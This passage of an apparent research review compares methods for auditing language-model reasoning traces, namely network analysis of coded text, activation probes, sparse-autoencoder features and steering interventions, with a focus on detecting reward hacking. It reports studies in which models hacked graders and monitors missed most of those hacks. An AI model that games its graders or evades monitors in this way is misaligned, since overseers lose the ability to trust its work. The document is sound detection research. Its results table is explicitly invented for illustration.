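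Lee and colleagues conclude that causal dependencies inside the model don't reflect the structure of the text. But the blocking method could have caused this mismatch. If a model calculates a number and restates it later, blocking the calculation may have little effect because the model can still read the copy. The experiment can't show which of the two conflicting measures is more accurate.

The result also means that an auditor testing an ENA network should compare each coded pair with other pairs the same distance apart. Blocking a step tends to have more effect on nearby steps, and ENA connects only nearby segments, so the blocking effects and ENA's connections would agree to some extent even if the codes were meaningless.

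Chang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *PRISM*, analyse the text and the activations together. A language model sorts the steps of a trace into setup, computation, verification and final answer. For each kind of step, an algorithm then groups the activations at the step's first token into a few recurring patterns, called regimes. A "bridge matrix" connects consecutive steps:

J(j, k) = P(next step is of kind c′ and starts in regime k | this step is of kind c and ends in regime j)

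A step "starts" at the model's first layer and "ends" at its last. The researchers applied this to four open models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters.

The text alone showed that failed traces tended to keep checking, returning from verification to computation 5.9 percentage points less often than correct traces did. The activations also revealed differences between steps with the same code. In one model's traces on science questions, setup steps that ended in one regime led to more setup 80 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for those that ended in another.

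An auditor might hope to get this sort of information from activations, since steps with the same code were followed by different steps. But the regimes come from the first token of each step, so they may partly reflect its opening word. A step that opens with "Wait" will have different activations from one that opens with "First", and the step after it will probably differ too. A useful test would be whether regimes predict the next step better than opening words do.

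Patterns in activations also need interpretation. Yu, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, grouped reasoning steps into five clusters by their activations, then read the steps and named the clusters by hand. In one set of results, they describe the cluster named "Answer Synthesis" as matching each option to the context, and "Detailed Option Evaluation" as drawing the reasoning together into a conclusion. These two names appear to be swapped. An ENA codebook can contain similar mistakes, but coders agree on the definitions before they see the results.

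The most detailed approach traces influence between features. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2025) replaced components of Llama 3.1 8B with transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but imitate what a component computes. For each reasoning step, they built a graph of which features influenced which, then trained a classifier to detect wrong steps from properties of the graph, such as its density. The classifier's AUC on arithmetic was .92, compared with .76 for the best alternative and .54 for a linear probe. Changing individual features also corrected some of the model's mistakes.

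So the structure of a network can reveal errors when its edges represent influence inside the model. But the method is far from practical. On grade-school word problems its AUC was .70, and catching 95 percent of the wrong steps would have required flagging about 80 percent of the correct ones. Zhao and colleagues also consider it too computationally intensive for routine checking.

### Reward hacking in the activations

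Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, fine-tuned one copy of a model on ordinary instructions and another on examples of reward hacking. They trained a classifier to tell the two copies apart by their sparse-autoencoder features, then tested it on copies fine-tuned on mixtures of the two datasets. Across three model families, the classifier's F1 scores on the mixed copies ranged from .76 to .95, measured against GPT-4o's judgements of the answers.

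These scores are encouraging, but the classifier's training labels recorded which copy wrote the text, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so it may have learned to recognise the style of the fine-tuning data. The experiment also treated GPT-4o's judgements as correct, so it couldn't show that activations reveal hacks that a language model misses when it reads the output.

To compare trace detectors with activation probes, researchers need to test both on the same hacks and label those hacks independently. Wang, Pham and colleagues came close to this with their test of Grift, which beat a trace monitor, but Grift uses gradients instead of a probe, and the monitor was an old model.

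### Features in place of codes

If features correspond to ideas, an auditor could use them as codes and build a co-occurrence network without human coders. Published work already covers most of what this would require. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) counts two features as co-occurring if both are active within the same block of 256 tokens, which resembles an ENA window except that it doesn't slide. Jiang, Sun and colleagues looked for pairs of features that appeared in the same documents more often than chance would predict, and ignored pairs with similar labels, such as "dog" and "pet". To test the method, they planted texts with odd combinations, such as Croatian with many emojis, in a collection of 1,000. It found the planted combinations. A language model that read the collection found them only some of the time, and its findings changed when the researchers shuffled the texts.

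This could uncover habits that no codebook describes. But 65,536 features make more than two billion pairs, and someone has to decide which pairs matter. Some may have no describable meaning. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) examined 120 pairs that were active together at least five times as often as expected by chance. Six had no pattern that the researchers could describe, even when the features coincided 18 times as often as expected.

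Features also change when researchers train the autoencoder again. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) compares features from separately trained autoencoders, including a pair of features that respond to words such as "mom" and "dad". Nearly all of the first feature's activity corresponded to activity in the second, but this made up only about 55 percent of the second's activity. If an auditor trained a separate autoencoder for each of two checkpoints, the resulting networks would have different nodes.

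Using the same autoencoder for both would avoid this problem. Jiang, Sun and colleagues do this by feeding all the text to a single "reader" model and recording that model's features. The method works even on text from closed models, and it found differences between datasets for between an eighth and half the cost of using a language model alone. But the features describe how the reader processes the text, not how the original model produced it. If the original model left something out of its trace, the reader can't recover it.

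### Comparing the methods

| | ENA | Linear probe | Sparse autoencoder | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it need the weights? | No, but it needs the full trace | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cost per trace | A language model has to code every segment | Almost nothing after training | Low after expensive training | At least one extra run of the model |
| What can it miss? | Anything absent from the text or the codebook | Anything without labelled examples | Anything the features don't capture | Effects that the model can also produce by another route |
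| How do researchers validate it? | Human coders, then outcomes of new traces | Outcomes on new problems | Examples of each feature, then outcomes | Equally strong pushes in other directions |
| Is the finding causal? | No | No | No | Yes, for the change tested |
| Can a non-specialist check it? | Yes, by reading the sentences behind a line | Only how often it is right | Partly, by reading the examples | Partly, by comparing outputs |

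Probes take much less compute to run. A model with 8 billion parameters performs about 16 billion arithmetic operations per token, and a probe on 4,096 activations adds about 8,000. A developer could therefore run a probe on every trace, whereas having a language model code every sentence might take more compute than generating the trace.

An outside auditor may have to rely on traces, because companies rarely release the weights of their leading models. If companies provide full traces, ENA can reduce 800 sentences to a few dozen connection strengths, and the auditor can apply the same codebook to models from different companies. A probe trained on one model generally doesn't work on another's activations. ENA's results are also easier to dispute than a probe's list of 4,096 weights, which an outsider would struggle to argue with. If a company thinks a line in the network is misleading,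 it can point to the sentences that produced it, and a judge or journalist can read them.

However, none of this helps if the text doesn't contain the evidence. With the minus-sign trick, for example, honest and hacked traces can have identical networks, but the activations might still differ. Yan and Hewitt trained models on contradictory rewards for three tasks. The coding models hacked at least 59 percent of the time and the models for the other two tasks at least 93 percent, and the monitor missed most of the hacks. A probe is a better first choice than a network for a developer who has the weights and wants to catch this sort of hack.

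To train and test the probe, the developer would still need to know which attempts were hacks. If hacks are rare, there will be few examples to use, and a probe trained on one exploit may not recognise another. Probes and features can also pick up things that merely accompany the behaviour of interest, so an auditor with access to activations still has to validate them. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) examines a "reasoning" feature that was more active when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but had almost no relation to whether the answer was right. In *From Stories to Features* (2026), incorrect traces were more strongly associated with "planning" and "slow thinking" than correct ones were. The difficulty of the problems could explain this, as with exploration in the Schoenfeld traces.

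### A combined test

ENA, probes and interventions could each do a different part of one investigation. For example, an auditor might have the weights of a model that writes programs and a secure set of tests that identifies most hacks.

The auditor would start by comparing the networks of hacked and honest traces on half the problems. If, for example, mentions of the grader connect more strongly to special-casing in the hacked traces, the auditor would commit to that hypothesis and not look for a better one.

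Next, the auditor would train a probe on activations from the sentences that mention the grader, to predict whether the finished program will be a hack. The labels should come from the secure tests, because a probe trained on labels from the codes might just learn to recognise words the coders had already marked. Because of what Han and colleagues found, the auditor should also leave out any mention of the grader that comes just before a special case. A second classifier should be trained on only the text up to the same point. If it predicts hacks on the other half of the problems as well as the probe does, the activations have not improved the prediction.

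A failed probe wouldn't prove that there is no internal signal, as the failure of linear probes in *Reasoning Theater* shows. Han and colleagues tested their probe's sensitivity by adding an artificial signal to the activations, and the probe still detected it at a tenth of full strength. An auditor could run the same test before giving up on finding a signal.

If the probe works, the auditor would steer the model away from the signal during the sentence about the grader and then let it finish normally. A random push of the same strength serves as a control. Cox and colleagues found that random pushes alone could change many answers, particularly in small models. These invented results show three ways the experiment could turn out:

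| Condition | Trace special-cases an input | Program is a hack | Program solves the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| No push | 60% | 50% | 35% |
| Random push | 57% | 47% | 34% |
| Push against the signal: result A | 25% | 20% | 62% |
| Push against the signal: result B | 25% | 49% | 36% |
| Push against the signal: result C | 25% | 20% | 12% |

Result A would be strong evidence that the signal contributes to hacking. In result B, the push changes what the model writes but not what it does, so the link in the network is at best a marker of hacking. In result C, the push has damaged the model, which writes fewer hacks because it writes fewer working programs of any kind. This is a realistic danger, since *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that when a reasoning model's most active features were suppressed, its answers lost their required formatting and its traces became longer but less informative.

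The auditor could also skip the network and search the features directly. *Causal Reward Adjustment* does this for a reward model. It finds the features associated with reward hacking, then recalculates the model's scores to remove their effect. This reduced reward hacking and improved accuracy, while intervening on random features had little effect.

That is a simpler procedure, and it has a precedent. The network's advantage is that it gives the auditor fewer hypotheses to test, in terms people can understand. At a threshold of .05, about 3,300 of 65,536 features would pass by chance, compared with about 3 of the 66 connections between a dozen codes. Researchers could measure whether this advantage is worth the effort of coding by running both searches on the same traces and counting how many of each method's hypotheses the intervention supports.

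An outside auditor of a closed model can carry out only the first step. The auditor could run the other two steps on an open model whose traces show the same pattern, but the results might not apply to the closed model, just as the warning sign in o3's games did not carry over to GPT-5.
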